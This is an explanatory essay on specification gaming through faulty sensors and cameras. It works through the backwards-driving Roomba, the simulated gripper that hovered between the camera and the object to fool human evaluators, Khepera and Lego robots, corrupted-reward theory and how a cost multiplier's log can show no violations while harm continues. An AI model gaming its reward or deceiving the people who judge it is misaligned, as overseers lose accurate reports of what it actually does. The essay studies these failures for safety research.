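# Documented cases of learning agents exploiting sensors and cameras

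## How a sensor reading becomes a reward or a penalty

A learning agent gets its score from instruments, and occasionally it learns behaviour that produces a good reading but a bad result. One owner penalised a robot vacuum for hitting things and reported that it learned to drive backwards, because it had no bumper sensors at the rear. People judged a simulated robot hand from camera images, and it hovered between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be grasping the object. After a change to a physics simulator, the penalty for contact forces was zero whatever the simulated robot did.

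Most agents of this kind learn by reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent's behaviour according to the scores it receives. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard setup. At each step the agent takes an action, such as a motor movement, and receives an observation, such as a camera image. Its policy is the learned rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, based on everything the agent has done and observed so far. The designer supplies a reward, a single number per step, and training changes the policy to increase the total. A cost is a similar number that measures harm, such as collisions or excess speed, and training should keep it down.

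*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that most reinforcement learning assumes the agent observes its reward directly, even when it can observe only part of its surroundings. A robot cleaning a real office can't directly observe whether the office is clean. It has only a camera with an imperfect view, and if it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it can earn the reward by blocking the camera's view.

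### The measurement chain and its gap

An instrument turns the state of the world, *s*, into a reading, *m = h(s)*. A formula then turns the reading into a measured cost, *c(m)*, and the learner receives that number. Anything that turns the state into a reading counts as an instrument here, including a switch, a camera together with the person or software that judges its pictures, or the variable in which a simulator stores a force. Some systems add a step. In reward modelling, for example, people judge the agent's behaviour, a network learns to predict their judgements, and the network's output serves as the reward.

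The chain can fail at *h*, when two states that differ in harm give the same reading, or at *c*, when an accurate reading gets the wrong score. Only failures at *h* are failures of the sensor or camera. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) retells a well-known failure at *c* from a Lego-stacking task. The designers wanted a red block on top of a blue one and rewarded the agent for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over instead. The height measurement was accurate, so a better sensor would not have prevented this.

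Write *c\*(s)* for the true cost, the harm the designer cares about. The measurement gap in a given state is then

*gap(s) = c\*(s) − c(h(s))*

A positive gap means that the instrument under-reports harm. (With rewards the flattering error runs the other way, a measured reward above the true one.) Now suppose the learner maximises reward *r* minus cost, with each unit of cost priced at λ. A line of algebra splits its score in two:

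*r − λ·c(h(s)) = [r − λ·c\*(s)] + λ·gap(s)*

The first bracket is the score the designer had in mind, and the rest is the gap multiplied by its weight, λ. The learner receives only the sum, so averaged over the situations a policy leads to, widening the gap raises its score exactly as much as reducing real harm by the same amount. Suppose there are two routes across a room, and λ = 1. The first earns a reward of 10 and does 2 units of harm, all of which the instrument registers, so it scores 8. The second earns 12 and does 9 units of harm, but the instrument registers only 1, so it scores 11 although its true score is 3. Training moves the policy to the second route because it scored higher when the agent tried both. The agent doesn't need to know that a gap exists.

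An agent can learn to exploit a measurement error only if it encounters the badly measured situation during training, since otherwise there is nothing to reinforce. The error must also differ enough between the available policies to change their ranking. An instrument that understates every policy's penalty by 3 shifts all the scores equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives the example of a robot cleaning a house with three rooms. Under the true reward, cleaning the attic is worth 1 and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen together is worth 2. A proxy reward that counts only the attic gives 1 and 0, which reverses the order. For this house, the paper calls a pair of rewards hackable exactly when there are two sets of rooms that they rank in opposite orders.

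*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives a mathematical treatment close to the chain above. It assigns each state a corruption function, which converts the true reward into the one the agent observes. In most states the function leaves the reward unchanged. In the paper's running example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so in that state it observes the maximum reward of 1 whatever the true reward is. Unlike ordinary sensor noise, this error does not average out. It also violates the assumption that observed and true rewards are always close, which fails in every example in the paper.

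Their paper also explains why an agent stays in such a place once it has found it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns the reward of a state only by being in that state, so if the reading there is too high, no reading from another state contradicts it. Even a cleverer learner cannot, in general, work out from the readings alone which of them are false. Everitt and colleagues prove that if any pattern of corruption is possible, every policy's worst-case loss of true reward is at least half that of the worst policy. This is because every combination of true rewards and corruptions has a counterpart, with high and low true rewards swapped, that produces identical observations. The robot therefore cannot tell whether the reward for the shower or the reward for baking cakes is false. They also construct cases with only a few corrupt states in which an agent that treats the observed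 reward merely as evidence about the true one does as badly as an agent that maximises the observed reward.

So correcting the error requires a second instrument or someone who knows how the first one works. In the recorded cases, a person usually found the error by looking.

### Limits on cost, and the multiplier that enforces them

A designer who fixes λ in advance has to guess how much a collision is worth in units of speed. Constrained reinforcement learning replaces the guess with a limit *d*:

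*maximise expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ d*

Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, state the problem in this form for teams of agents, with the cost summed over an episode. The usual way to solve it keeps the price λ, now called a multiplier, but lets it move during training:

*λ ← max(0, λ + η(measured cost − d))*

Here η is a small step size. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which derives its costs from logical rules about behaviour over time, uses exactly this update. When the measured cost is above the limit, λ rises and violations are penalised more heavily. When the cost is below the limit, λ falls, though never below zero, and the policy is freer to pursue reward. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel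 (2020) compare the rule to integral control, in which a controller responds to accumulated error. They add that it tends to overshoot and oscillate, so agents break the limit during training.

All of this depends on the measured cost. With *d* = 5 and η = 0.1, a measured cost of 9 raises λ by 0.4. If the instrument detects only 3 of those 9 units, λ falls by 0.2, which weakens the penalty even though the real harm is nearly twice the limit. The policy is then not penalized for the harm that the instrument misses, and because λ has fallen, it also receives a smaller penalty for the harm that the instrument detects.

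Shmueli and Shperberg address a related problem. Their agents learn mostly inside a learned simulator, which can mispredict both costs and rewards. They therefore set the multiplier from "measured cost", the cost counted in real episodes rather than imagined ones. This guards against errors in the simulator but not against errors in the count itself, which they take as given. In their experiments, the count comes from the benchmark (lost units in StarCraft battles, speeding by simulated robots). They also show that the results depend heavily on the size of the multiplier. When it was five times the level at which cost and reward weigh equally, their StarCraft agents avoided combat altogether and won no battles.

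A dead instrument returns the same reading whatever the agent does. If λ is fixed, the cost term subtracts the same constant from every policy's score, so the penalty has no effect on training. If λ moves and the reading is stuck above the limit, λ rises without end, and somebody watching the training curves will probably notice. If the reading is stuck at zero, λ falls to zero and stays there, and the log shows an agent that never breaks the limit.

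### Gaming, tampering and two questions

Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Reward tampering means interfering with the process that computes the reward, rather than exploiting a flaw in how the reward is defined. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of the best-known catalogue of such cases, includes an example of each from GenProg, a program that repairs other programs by a kind of artificial evolution. When GenProg was asked to fix a sorting program and the test was whether the output was in order, it gamed the specification by producing a version that always returned an empty list, which counts as in order. Another test compared the program's output with a file of correct answers, and GenProg tampered with it by producing a version that deleted the file and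 returned nothing.

Tampering is harder to distinguish from legitimate behaviour when sensors are involved. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes tampering that corrupts the reward function's input but leaves the function itself unchanged. It defines this as changing the relationship between task-relevant features and the information the reward function receives, beyond the range the designer intended. A robot can legitimately change that relationship by turning its head, but it is tampering if it holds a picture in front of the camera, even though the camera still accurately shows what is in front of it.

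I don't think the definition settles every case, because it rests on an intended range that designers seldom write down.

Everitt and colleagues also describe tampering in general as excluding gaming, but then call input tampering a type of gaming, so the two labels overlap in the sensor cases.

Asking whether the agent would have learned a different policy from accurate sensor readings sorts the cases better than their labels do. Inaccurate readings may not have affected the policy, if the agent would have behaved the same way for other reasons. The clean test is to repair the sensor, train the agent again and compare the two policies. Where nobody has done that, the answer is only an inference from the agent's behaviour, though it may be a good one.

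Cases differ in whether the agent caused the false reading or went where the sensor was already blind. A dead instrument's reading was false before the agent moved, so the agent did not cause it. An agent that holds a picture in front of the lens does cause the false reading. The robot in the shower is an intermediate case, because it walked in but the water produced the false reading.

Neither question concerns intent. According to the catalogue, the robot hand would "pretend" to grasp the object to trick the human evaluator. The behaviour fits that description, but it also fits a policy that drifted towards whatever people approved of. Training needs only a higher score to produce such a policy.

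### The catalogues and the quality of the evidence

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, published *Specification Gaming Examples* in April 2018 with 30 examples, most of them gathered from earlier lists by other people. Readers add to it through a public form, and by April 2020 Krakovna and colleagues counted around 60. She includes a case only if the behaviour meets the stated objective and clearly defeats its purpose, so a solution that is merely surprising or clumsy does not qualify. Each entry gives a short description, the authors, the original source and often the person or page that passed it on. The sources range from journal articles to YouTube videos. For one entry, about a robot arm that slid a block to its target by moving the whole table, the source is an issue filed on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The vacuum entry quotes a tweet and credits a Tumblr blog for finding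 it. The list does not record whether anyone repeated the results.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects anecdotes from researchers who breed programs and virtual creatures. These researchers copy them with random changes and keep those that score best on a fitness function, the equivalent of a reward. The organisers sent a call to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and printed 32. Each is a first-hand account, and the people who submitted them are named as co-authors. Two of the paper's four categories bear on instruments. One is misspecified fitness functions, and the other is "unintended debugging", in which evolution finds and exploits a fault in software or hardware that nobody knew about. The remaining two cover solutions that exceeded the experimenters' expectations and solutions that resemble those of living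 things.

Lehman and colleagues explain why so few cases are recorded. Researchers who find such a fault usually fix it and move on, and the story survives as a joke told at conferences, with details lost or embellished. Both catalogues include only agents that exploited a fault, because nobody submits one that had a blind sensor and never took advantage of it. Neither catalogue can therefore show how often agents exploit such faults.

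The evidence for these cases comes in four grades. A personal remark, such as a tweet, shows that somebody reported the behaviour, but a reader cannot check anything more without the code or a log. In a laboratory's blog post, the people who built the system describe it, often with footage, but they chose the clip and may give few of the settings. With a bug report that includes code, anyone can reproduce the false reading in minutes, though there may be no trained agent. A paper normally gives the method and measurements, but it may cover the relevant episode in a single sentence with no numbers. The grades can also differ within a case, as when anyone can confirm from code that a reading was false, but the only evidence of what an agent did with it is a remark.

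## Collisions the sensor cannot feel: the vacuum that drove backwards

The record of the vacuum case is three sentences posted on Twitter under the name Custard Smingleigh, which *Specification Gaming Examples* reprints in full. Smingleigh had connected a neural network to a Roomba, iRobot's robot vacuum, to teach it to get around without bumping into things. The reward encouraged speed and discouraged hits on the bumper sensors. "It learnt to drive backwards," Smingleigh wrote, "because there are no bumpers on the back."

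The catalogue gives the tweet's address but not its date. The address ends in an ID number that encodes when the tweet was posted, which was 00:18 UTC on 8 November 2018, still 7 November in the Americas. The catalogue came out that April, so the vacuum case was added later.

### Which collisions the bumper registers

*Don't Fear the Robot* (Jones, 2020), by one of the Roomba's inventors, explains how the bumper works. The bumper has a left and a right switch, and a collision closes one or both. In Jones's simplified account, the factory program consists of two behaviours. Cruise drives the robot forward and ignores every sensor. Escape takes over when a switch closes and spins the robot away from the side that was hit. The body is round and the drive wheels sit on its diameter, so the robot can always turn on the spot to get clear.

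Explain that Stuff's *Roomba® robot vacuum cleaners* includes a labelled drawing from iRobot's patent, with the obstacle bumper at the front. An infrared sensor above the bumper detects walls ahead so that the robot slows down before it reaches them, and infrared sensors underneath detect stairs. Neither account mentions a sensor that registers contact at the rear. Smingleigh didn't name the model, but the remark about the back is consistent with both descriptions.

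A front bumper is enough for a program that only drives forward. Jones writes that the robot has only the components its task requires, and a rear switch on the factory Roomba would hardly ever have closed. Smingleigh kept the sensor but replaced the program with one that could choose its direction of travel. When the robot backs into a chair leg, the front switches stay open, just as they do on an empty floor. This reading is correct for the front bumper, and the error comes from using it to count all collisions.

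### What Smingleigh did not report

Smingleigh gave no algorithm, training time or code, and no count of collisions before or after training. The catalogue's video column is empty for this entry. The tweet doesn't mention a collision in reverse, so it is an inference, though a natural one, that the robot was still hitting things. In a fairly open room it might have backed around safely, and the missing bumper would have done little harm.

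The "because" in the tweet is Smingleigh's own explanation, and at least one other fits the facts. If the scheme rewarded speed in either direction, a network that happened to start out in reverse would have received the same reward for speed as one that started out forwards. Training might then have kept an early habit unrelated to the bumper. Two tests, neither of which Smingleigh reported, would help to separate these explanations. One is to repeat the training from several random starting points. If chance set the direction, some of the robots should end up driving forwards. A more direct test is to add a strip of switches along the back. If the lack of sensors there was the reason, the preference for reverse should disappear.

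It would also help to know what input the network received. If it steered using only the front sensors, a robot driving backwards avoided the penalties for hitting obstacles but also lost its information about where they were.

Nobody seems to have published a reproduction. In the closest published work, *Simulating Coverage Path Planning with Roomba*, Chuchro (2022) used deep reinforcement learning to train a simulated Roomba to cover rooms with obstacles it had not met before. That robot also had its bumper sensors at the front, but it could only turn or drive forward, so it could not learn whether reversing earned more reward.

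Researchers can get better evidence by building the flaw in on purpose. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) uses a small simulated cleaning world with a known gap between the stated and the intended reward, so it can measure exactly how much a remedy helps. The same approach would suit the Roomba, since a simulator can record every collision, including those the bumper misses.

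### When reversing pays

Training favours reversing only if it scores better than the alternatives, which depends on more than the lack of a rear bumper. In an example with invented numbers, a robot earns 1 point for every metre it covers and loses 5 for every hit the bumper registers.

The robot can drive forward carefully at 0.20 metres per second and hit nothing. It can also drive forward at 0.30 metres per second, hitting something every 10 seconds and turning away at once, or it can reverse at the same speed. Suppose it also hits something every 10 seconds in reverse, but no switch closes, so it pushes against the obstacle for 2 seconds before it happens to come free, losing a fifth of its time.

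| Policy | Points for distance, per second | Recorded penalty, per second | Score per second | Score if every collision counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful forward | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Fast forward | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Reversing | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 | −0.26 |

Reversing has the highest recorded score but the lowest true score. The two differ by 0.50 points per second, which is the penalty for collisions that the bumper never registers.

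In general, let *v_r* be the speed in reverse and *f* the fraction of time lost to unrecorded collisions. Let *v_c* be the fastest forward speed without hits, *v_f* the speed of fast forward driving, *n* its recorded hits per second and *p* the penalty per hit. Reversing wins when

*v_r(1 − f) > v_c* and *v_r(1 − f) > v_f − p·n*

The first inequality is equivalent to *f < 1 − v_c/v_r*. With the invented speeds, the right-hand side is one third, so reversing beats careful driving as long as the robot spends less than a third of its time stuck. The inequality also implies that a robot able to drive forwards at full speed without hitting anything gains nothing by reversing. But that skill takes training, and a beginner probably crashes a lot in both directions. Reversing may therefore look best before the robot has learned to steer, and a learner that settles on it then may never practise driving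 forwards.

The penalty *p* appears only on the forward side of the second inequality. At 0.5 points per hit, fast forward driving scores 0.25, which is more than reversing scores. Above 0.6 points, reversing scores more. If an owner sees the robot crash and raises the penalty from 0.5 to 5, the robot reverses instead of driving carefully, because reversing outscores careful driving at any penalty.

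Even a poor rear sensor would change this. If it registered a fraction *q* of the rear collisions, reversing would score 0.24 − 0.5*q*, which falls below the 0.20 for careful driving once *q* exceeds 0.08. With a penalty of 5, a sensor that detected one rear collision in ten would be enough. With a smaller penalty, it would have to detect a larger share.

The example assumes that the robot earns points for the distance it actually travels. Smingleigh didn't explain how the scheme measured speed. If it calculated speed from wheel rotation, it would have another weak point, because wheels that slip against a wall keep turning. A robot reversing against a wall would then score the full 0.30 without moving.

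### The same robot under a collision limit

Suppose the owner replaces the fixed penalty with a limit of one hit per minute. The penalty per hit becomes the multiplier λ, which starts at 5. Each update adds to λ half the difference between the recorded hits per minute and the limit.

While the robot reverses, it collides six times a minute, but the bumper records none of the collisions. Each update therefore lowers the penalty weight λ by 0.5, and after ten updates λ is zero. With an accurate sensor, each update would have raised λ by 2.5. The training log shows no recorded hits and no remaining penalty, just as it would if the robot had learned to avoid collisions.

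λ then stays at zero if the learner has stopped trying to drive forwards. If it still experiments, it will find that driving forwards fast scores better than reversing once λ is below 0.6. In the simplest case, it always switches at once to whichever policy scores best. When λ reaches 0.5, the robot drives forwards, the bumper records six hits in a minute, and λ jumps to 3. The robot then reverses for five updates until λ is back at 0.5, and the cycle repeats. Over each six-update cycle, the recorded hits average exactly one per minute, so the limit appears to be met, although the robot has been colliding six times a minute in both directions. A real learner changes its policy gradually, so its cycle would be less regular.

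Wheel slip would remove even this disturbance. If spinning wheels count as speed, reversing scores as much as fast forward driving when λ is zero and more when λ is above zero, so turning round would not raise the robot's score.

Inspecting the bumper would not help much either, because it still responds when pressed. The owner would have to compare the log with the robot's actual collisions or notice that it was driving backwards.

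### A Lego robot that had no reverse command

Another robot that went backwards is better documented, though its sensor was not the problem. In *Lego Mindstorms Robots as a Platform for Teaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew (2004) tested whether the kits were suitable for teaching. The robot ran Sarsa on board, a learning algorithm that estimates how much reward each action will lead to and corrects the estimate using the reward it receives and the action it takes next. Vamplew applied it to two tasks, with differing results.

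According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, which credits Vamplew himself for the entry, one robot could turn left, turn right or move forward, and was rewarded for staying on a track. It learned to reverse along a straight section by alternating left and right turns, rather than follow the track around its curves as the designer expected. The entry doesn't explain how this worked, but if each turn pulled one side of the robot back a little, two opposite turns would leave it facing the same way and slightly further back.

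A robot that shuffles back and forth on the straight is on the track, so its reward was correct under the rule as written. A perfect track sensor would have produced the same reward and probably the same policy. The fault was in the rule, which rewarded being on the track but not progress along it. Following a curve earns no more reward per step than staying on the straight, and it risks losing the line.

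The robot's sensors could not measure how far along the track it was, so the designer could not simply reward progress. The eventual fix was an extra reward for the forward action, which required no new sensor. With the Roomba, by contrast, the owner was already penalising the right thing, collisions, but its sensors missed some of them.

Not every extra reward would have worked on the Lego robot. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* recalls a result that Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 about rewards of the form

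*F(s, a, s′) = γφ(s′) − φ(s)*

Here φ assigns a value to each state, *s* and *s′* are the states before and after an action *a*, and γ is the factor by which the learner discounts later rewards. Designers add such terms to speed up learning without changing the best policy. So if shuffling on the straight was the best policy under the original reward, it would have remained the best after any addition of this kind. But a bonus for the forward action can change which policy is best, because it rewards the robot for the action itself, wherever the action leads.

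### Khepera robots that turned to face the walls

A much older experiment provides the strongest evidence against a simple rule that robots drive towards their blind side. Floreano and Mondada (1994), in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, bred controllers for Khepera, a round robot 55 millimetres across that can drive equally fast in both directions. It had eight infrared proximity sensors, six on one side and two on the other. A small neural network connected them to the two wheels. Each controller drove the real robot for 80 actions of 300 milliseconds in a looping corridor 8 to 12 centimetres wide, and the program bred the next generation from those that scored well. Each generation had 80 controllers and took about 39 minutes.

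The score for each controller was

*Φ = V(1 − √Δv)(1 − i)*

All three variables run from 0 to 1. *V* is the average rotation speed of the wheels, *Δv* is the difference between their signed speeds, and *i* is the activation of the most active proximity sensor. To score well, a robot has to move fast and straight while keeping away from walls. Because of the square root, even slight turning lowers the score substantially. With *V* = 0.6, *Δv* = 0.04 and *i* = 0.3, for example, the score is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.34, which is a fifth lower than if the robot drove straight.

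Floreano and Mondada point out that the formula has two equal maxima, one for driving forward and one for driving backward. *On the Generalization Capability of Evolved Counter-propagation Neuro-controllers for Robot Navigation* (2020), which uses a function with the same three terms, likewise describes *V* as high for fast motion in either direction. The Khepera score also came entirely from the robot's own instruments. *Advantages of Task-Specific Multi-Objective Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics* explains that the robot had no access to its absolute position, so the score had to use the proximity sensors and the wheel encoders, which measure rotation. Floreano and Mondada also wanted a robot that could assess its own performance without an outside observer. Like Smingleigh's setup, the Khepera's rewarded speed in either direction and measured obstacles with sensors that covered one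 side much better than the other.

Yet Floreano and Mondada write that in all the experiments the robots began early on to travel towards the side with more sensors. Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, report the same for the best robots in all three populations. Floreano co-wrote both papers, so the later one is not an independent check, but the result did not depend on a single run.

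Both papers give much the same reason. Robots that led with the two-sensor side tended to get stuck in corners or fail to detect a wall they had hit sideways, and their controllers soon died out. So the Khepera had blind spots too. A wall that no sensor detects leaves *i* low, which makes the score higher than it should be. But a jammed robot turns its wheels slowly, so the collision presumably reduced *V* even when it didn't raise *i*. Because the score multiplies its factors, a robot that has almost stopped scores close to zero, however low *i* is.

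The rear was also only partly blind. Its two sensors still raised *i* when a wall came near, and the final networks used them to steer away from things approaching from behind. Most importantly, proximity sensors detect obstacles before contact, and the robot steered by the same readings that were used in its score. Driving with the six sensors in front gave it better information about what lay ahead. A contact switch closes only on impact, when the robot has already incurred the penalty.

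The condition for reversing fits both outcomes. The best Khepera controllers learned to drive forward without touching the walls, at a speed that reversing could not have improved. When *v_c* equals *v_r*, a reversing robot falls behind if it loses any time at all. In the invented Roomba example, careful driving reduces speed by a third, while reversing reduces it by only a fifth.

In the same experiment, Khepera could reach 80 millimetres per second, but the best robots peaked at 48, even when evolution continued to the 200th generation. The sensors updated every 300 milliseconds, so at top speed the robot would have covered 24 millimetres between readings. Floreano and Keller report that collisions became frequent when the researchers artificially raised the speed. Here the poor sensor made the robots drive more slowly, because failing to detect a wall reduced their own score.

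Floreano and Keller also describe Khepera robots that did evolve to drive backwards. They were prey in a pursuit experiment, scored by how long they survived before a predator touched them. Some waited until a predator approached and then backed away, and a later version kept the side with the most sensors facing the predator as it retreated. These robots reversed to keep the predator in view, so a robot's direction of travel alone doesn't show that it is exploiting a blind spot.

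The comparison between the Roomba and Khepera experiments is limited because they differ in their sensors, scoring formulas and probably learning methods, and nobody has changed one of these at a time. Testing a Khepera with front contact switches in place of its proximity sensors would be an easy way to find out which difference matters most.

### Whether a design mistake counts as gaming

An engineer might call the Roomba case a plain design mistake. The owner rewarded speed in any direction but penalized only contacts at the front, and the robot did what it was rewarded for. On this view, the problem was a missing switch at the back, and describing the behavior as gaming implies cunning that the robot did not need.

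*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a set of small simulated worlds for testing safety problems, acknowledges that its tests can seem unfair to people who think a well-designed agent should optimise exactly the reward it is given. The paper argues that designers may specify the wrong reward, so they want agents that follow the spirit of an objective rather than its letter.

This is a reasonable goal for research but a weak criticism of the Roomba. As far as the tweet shows, the network had no way to work out that bumping into things backwards also mattered, because its reward was its only evidence of what the owner wanted. The objection is therefore right about blame and about the case not being evidence of cunning.

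A design mistake can also be specification gaming, because the definition doesn't depend on who was at fault. The label fits if the robot kept colliding with obstacles in reverse, but it is harder to defend if the robot avoided them while driving backwards.

Calling it a mistake also only partly explains the exploit. Chuchro's simulated robot has its bumper sensors at the front too, but it didn't develop the exploit because it could not reverse. The Khepera score gave equal credit for driving in either direction and relied on sensors that were sparse at the rear, and the robots turned the side with more sensors to the walls. An engineer could have found a similar flaw in each of these designs before training. Whether a robot learns to exploit the flaw depends on which movements it can make and how training penalizes them.

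The obvious repairs for the Roomba are to add a rear switch, reward only forward speed, or remove the reverse command. Removing the command may not be enough, since the Lego robot went backwards without ever having one. A Roomba drives each wheel with a separate motor, so if its turns can run one wheel backwards while the other stands still, a left turn followed by a right turn would move it back in the same way. Before removing a command, a designer would need to check what the remaining ones can do together.

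## Depth a single camera cannot show: the gripper that only appeared to grasp

Nearly everything known about the gripper case comes from one passage in OpenAI's blog post *Learning from human preferences* (13 June 2017). OpenAI and DeepMind's safety team had trained simulated robots by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which came closer to the goal. One robot was supposed to grasp items, but it instead held its manipulator between the camera and the object, which made it look as if it was grasping. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth, and they write that this addressed the problem.

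OpenAI's post includes an animation of the false grasp. OpenAI points out the white lines in it, so the footage of the failure already contains the remedy, and the post doesn't explain why. The researchers may have replayed an old policy in the new scene, or the robot may have kept hovering for a while after they added the lines. Krakovna and colleagues, who retold the case in 2020, also show an animation, in which a simulated hand hovers near a yellow sphere on a platform.

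OpenAI gave no success rate, no number of evaluators for this task and no results from before or after the change. A short program could have counted true and false grasps, because the simulator had to track the positions of the hand and the object at every step.

The accompanying paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), doesn't give the figures either. It reports eight simulated robotics tasks, and its appendix prints the instructions evaluators received for each. In five tasks a robot has to move or stay upright, two involve balancing pendulums, and in the last an arm has to bring its tip close to a target. None involves grasping, and neither do the paper's three extra behaviours (a backflip, running on one leg, and keeping level with other cars in a driving game). Krakovna and colleagues nevertheless credit their animation to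 this paper.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes the case among 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour. It adds that the evaluators watched from only one viewpoint, which OpenAI's wording implies but doesn't state. Most of the paper's anecdotes are new first-hand accounts, but it cites the blog post for this one, so the later versions are not independent evidence.

### How people's choices become a reward

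The Roomba's owner wrote a formula for the penalty, but Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks where nobody can write one, though people recognise good behaviour when they see it. Their system trains two neural networks side by side, a policy and a reward model that scores the policy's behaviour at each step.

Three processes run at the same time. In the first, the policy acts in the simulator, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the reward that the reward model predicts. The second selects pairs of clips of the robot's behaviour and sends them to a person, who picks the better clip, declares a tie or presses "can't tell". The third refits the reward model to all the answers so far.

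The clips last 1 to 2 seconds, and the hired evaluators took 3 to 5 seconds to compare an average pair. With 700 answers per task, the system did nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward on all eight robot tasks. People judge only a small part of what the robot does. Training OpenAI's backflip took about 900 answers and less than an hour of a person's time, while the reward model scored all of the policy's roughly 70 hours of simulated experience.

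To turn choices into numbers, the reward model uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. Let *R₁* and *R₂* be the predicted rewards of two clips, each summed over the steps in the clip. The model's predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is

*P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))*

Only the difference between the two rewards matters, as rearranging the formula shows:

*R₁ − R₂ = ln(P / (1 − P))*

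If people choose each clip half the time, the difference is 0. If they choose the first clip three times out of four, the difference is ln 3, or about 1.1. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings gives one player's chance of beating the other. Training adjusts the reward model so that its predicted probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

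The comparisons continue throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all of them at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long, repetitive rallies. The reward model had learned only part of what people wanted. If comparisons continue, an evaluator sees these rallies and marks them down.

That safeguard depends on the evaluator recognising the bad behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish between a reward model that generalises badly from correct answers, as in Pong, and one trained on wrong answers, as in the grasping task. Further answers correct the Pong error, but evaluators in the grasping task would repeat their mistake as long as they saw the same misleading picture.

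### What a camera image leaves out

The geometry is simple. Put the camera at the origin, looking along the Z axis. A point at sideways position *X*, height *Y* and distance *Z* appears in the image at

*x = fX/Z* and *y = fY/Z*

where *f* is the focal length. If *X*, *Y* and *Z* are all multiplied by the same number, it cancels and the image position stays the same. Every point on a straight line through the camera therefore lands on the same pixel, and the image shows whichever opaque surface is nearest. A pixel records the direction of a surface but not its distance.

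In an invented example, the focal length *f* is 500 pixels, and an object is 1 metre from the camera and 10 centimetres to the right. The object appears 50 pixels to the right of the image's centre. A hand 0.9 metres away and 9 centimetres to the right appears at the same point, although it is 10 centimetres closer to the camera.

Apparent size gives a clue to depth. A hand 10 centimetres wide covers 50 pixels at 1 metre and about 56 at 0.9 metres. An evaluator would have to know how large the hand should look and notice a six-pixel difference in a clip lasting a second or two. Overlap doesn't distinguish a false grasp from a real one, because a real grasp also puts part of the hand in front of the object. Shadows and a moving viewpoint help people judge depth too, but a bare simulated scene may have no shadows, and a fixed camera's viewpoint doesn't move.

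The false grasp would have been obvious from the side, where a camera 1 metre away would show the 10-centimetre gap between hand and object as 50 pixels of empty space. The evaluators had a poor viewing angle, and nothing in the record suggests they were careless.

Christiano and colleagues had already removed another quantity that video doesn't show. The standard versions of their robot tasks penalise large torques, the twisting forces at the joints, and the researchers dropped those penalties because evaluators can't see torques. Running is still a sensible task without the penalties, but grasping depends on the distance between hand and object, so that can't be left out.

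They also compared the human evaluators with a synthetic one, a program that always prefers the clip with the higher true reward and so cannot be fooled by an illusion. On all but one of the robot tasks, human answers were between half as efficient and equally efficient as the synthetic ones. On the remaining task, they were clearly better. The video seems to have shown people most of what they needed on those tasks. The same comparison on the grasping task would have measured how much the illusion affected learning.

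### Why the false grasp can win

Suppose evaluators compare a clip of a false grasp with a clip in which the hand is nowhere near the object, and they prefer the false grasp 90% of the time. The fitted rewards of the two clips then differ by

*ln(0.9 / 0.1) = ln 9 ≈ 2.2*

The full method also assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time, which makes the difference ln 17, or about 2.8. This assumption is meant to account for slips that favour neither clip, so it doesn't correct a mistake that most evaluators make in the same direction. Here it even increases the reward for the false grasp.

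The "can't tell" button offers limited protection because the program discards those answers. If 100 evaluators see the pair and 60 of them suspect something and press "can't tell", the program fits the reward model only to the other 40. If 36 of those 40 prefer the false grasp, the difference is again ln 9, the same as if nobody had had any doubts.

If evaluators can't distinguish a false grasp from a real one, they declare a tie or split evenly, and the fitted difference in reward is 0. Both receive 2.2 more reward per clip than no grasp, and the policy tends toward whichever it can achieve sooner and more reliably.

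Suppose an episode lasts ten clips and any clip that doesn't appear to show a grasp gets zero reward. A robot that hovers gets into position within one clip and stays there, so it collects 9 × 2.2, or about 20. A robot that tries to grasp properly needs three clips to close its fingers and succeeds six times out of ten, so it collects 0.6 × 7 × 2.2 on average, or about 9.

Hovering can win even if evaluators can partly tell it from a real grasp. In this example, the real grasp scores as much as hovering only if each clip of it is worth 4.7, which is 2.5 more than a false grasp. By the formula, evaluators would have to pick the real grasp over the false one about 92% of the time. If the robot had already learned to grasp without fail, 65% would be enough. Faint depth cues can therefore steer a skilled robot toward real grasping but do little for a beginner, and the robot settles on a strategy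 while it is still a beginner. The Roomba may have had the same problem if reversing earned the most reward before it had learned to steer.

Random movement is also probably more likely to produce a false grasp than a real one. A hand moving at random will sometimes pass between the camera and the object, but to pick the object up by accident, it must reach the right place in all three dimensions and then close.

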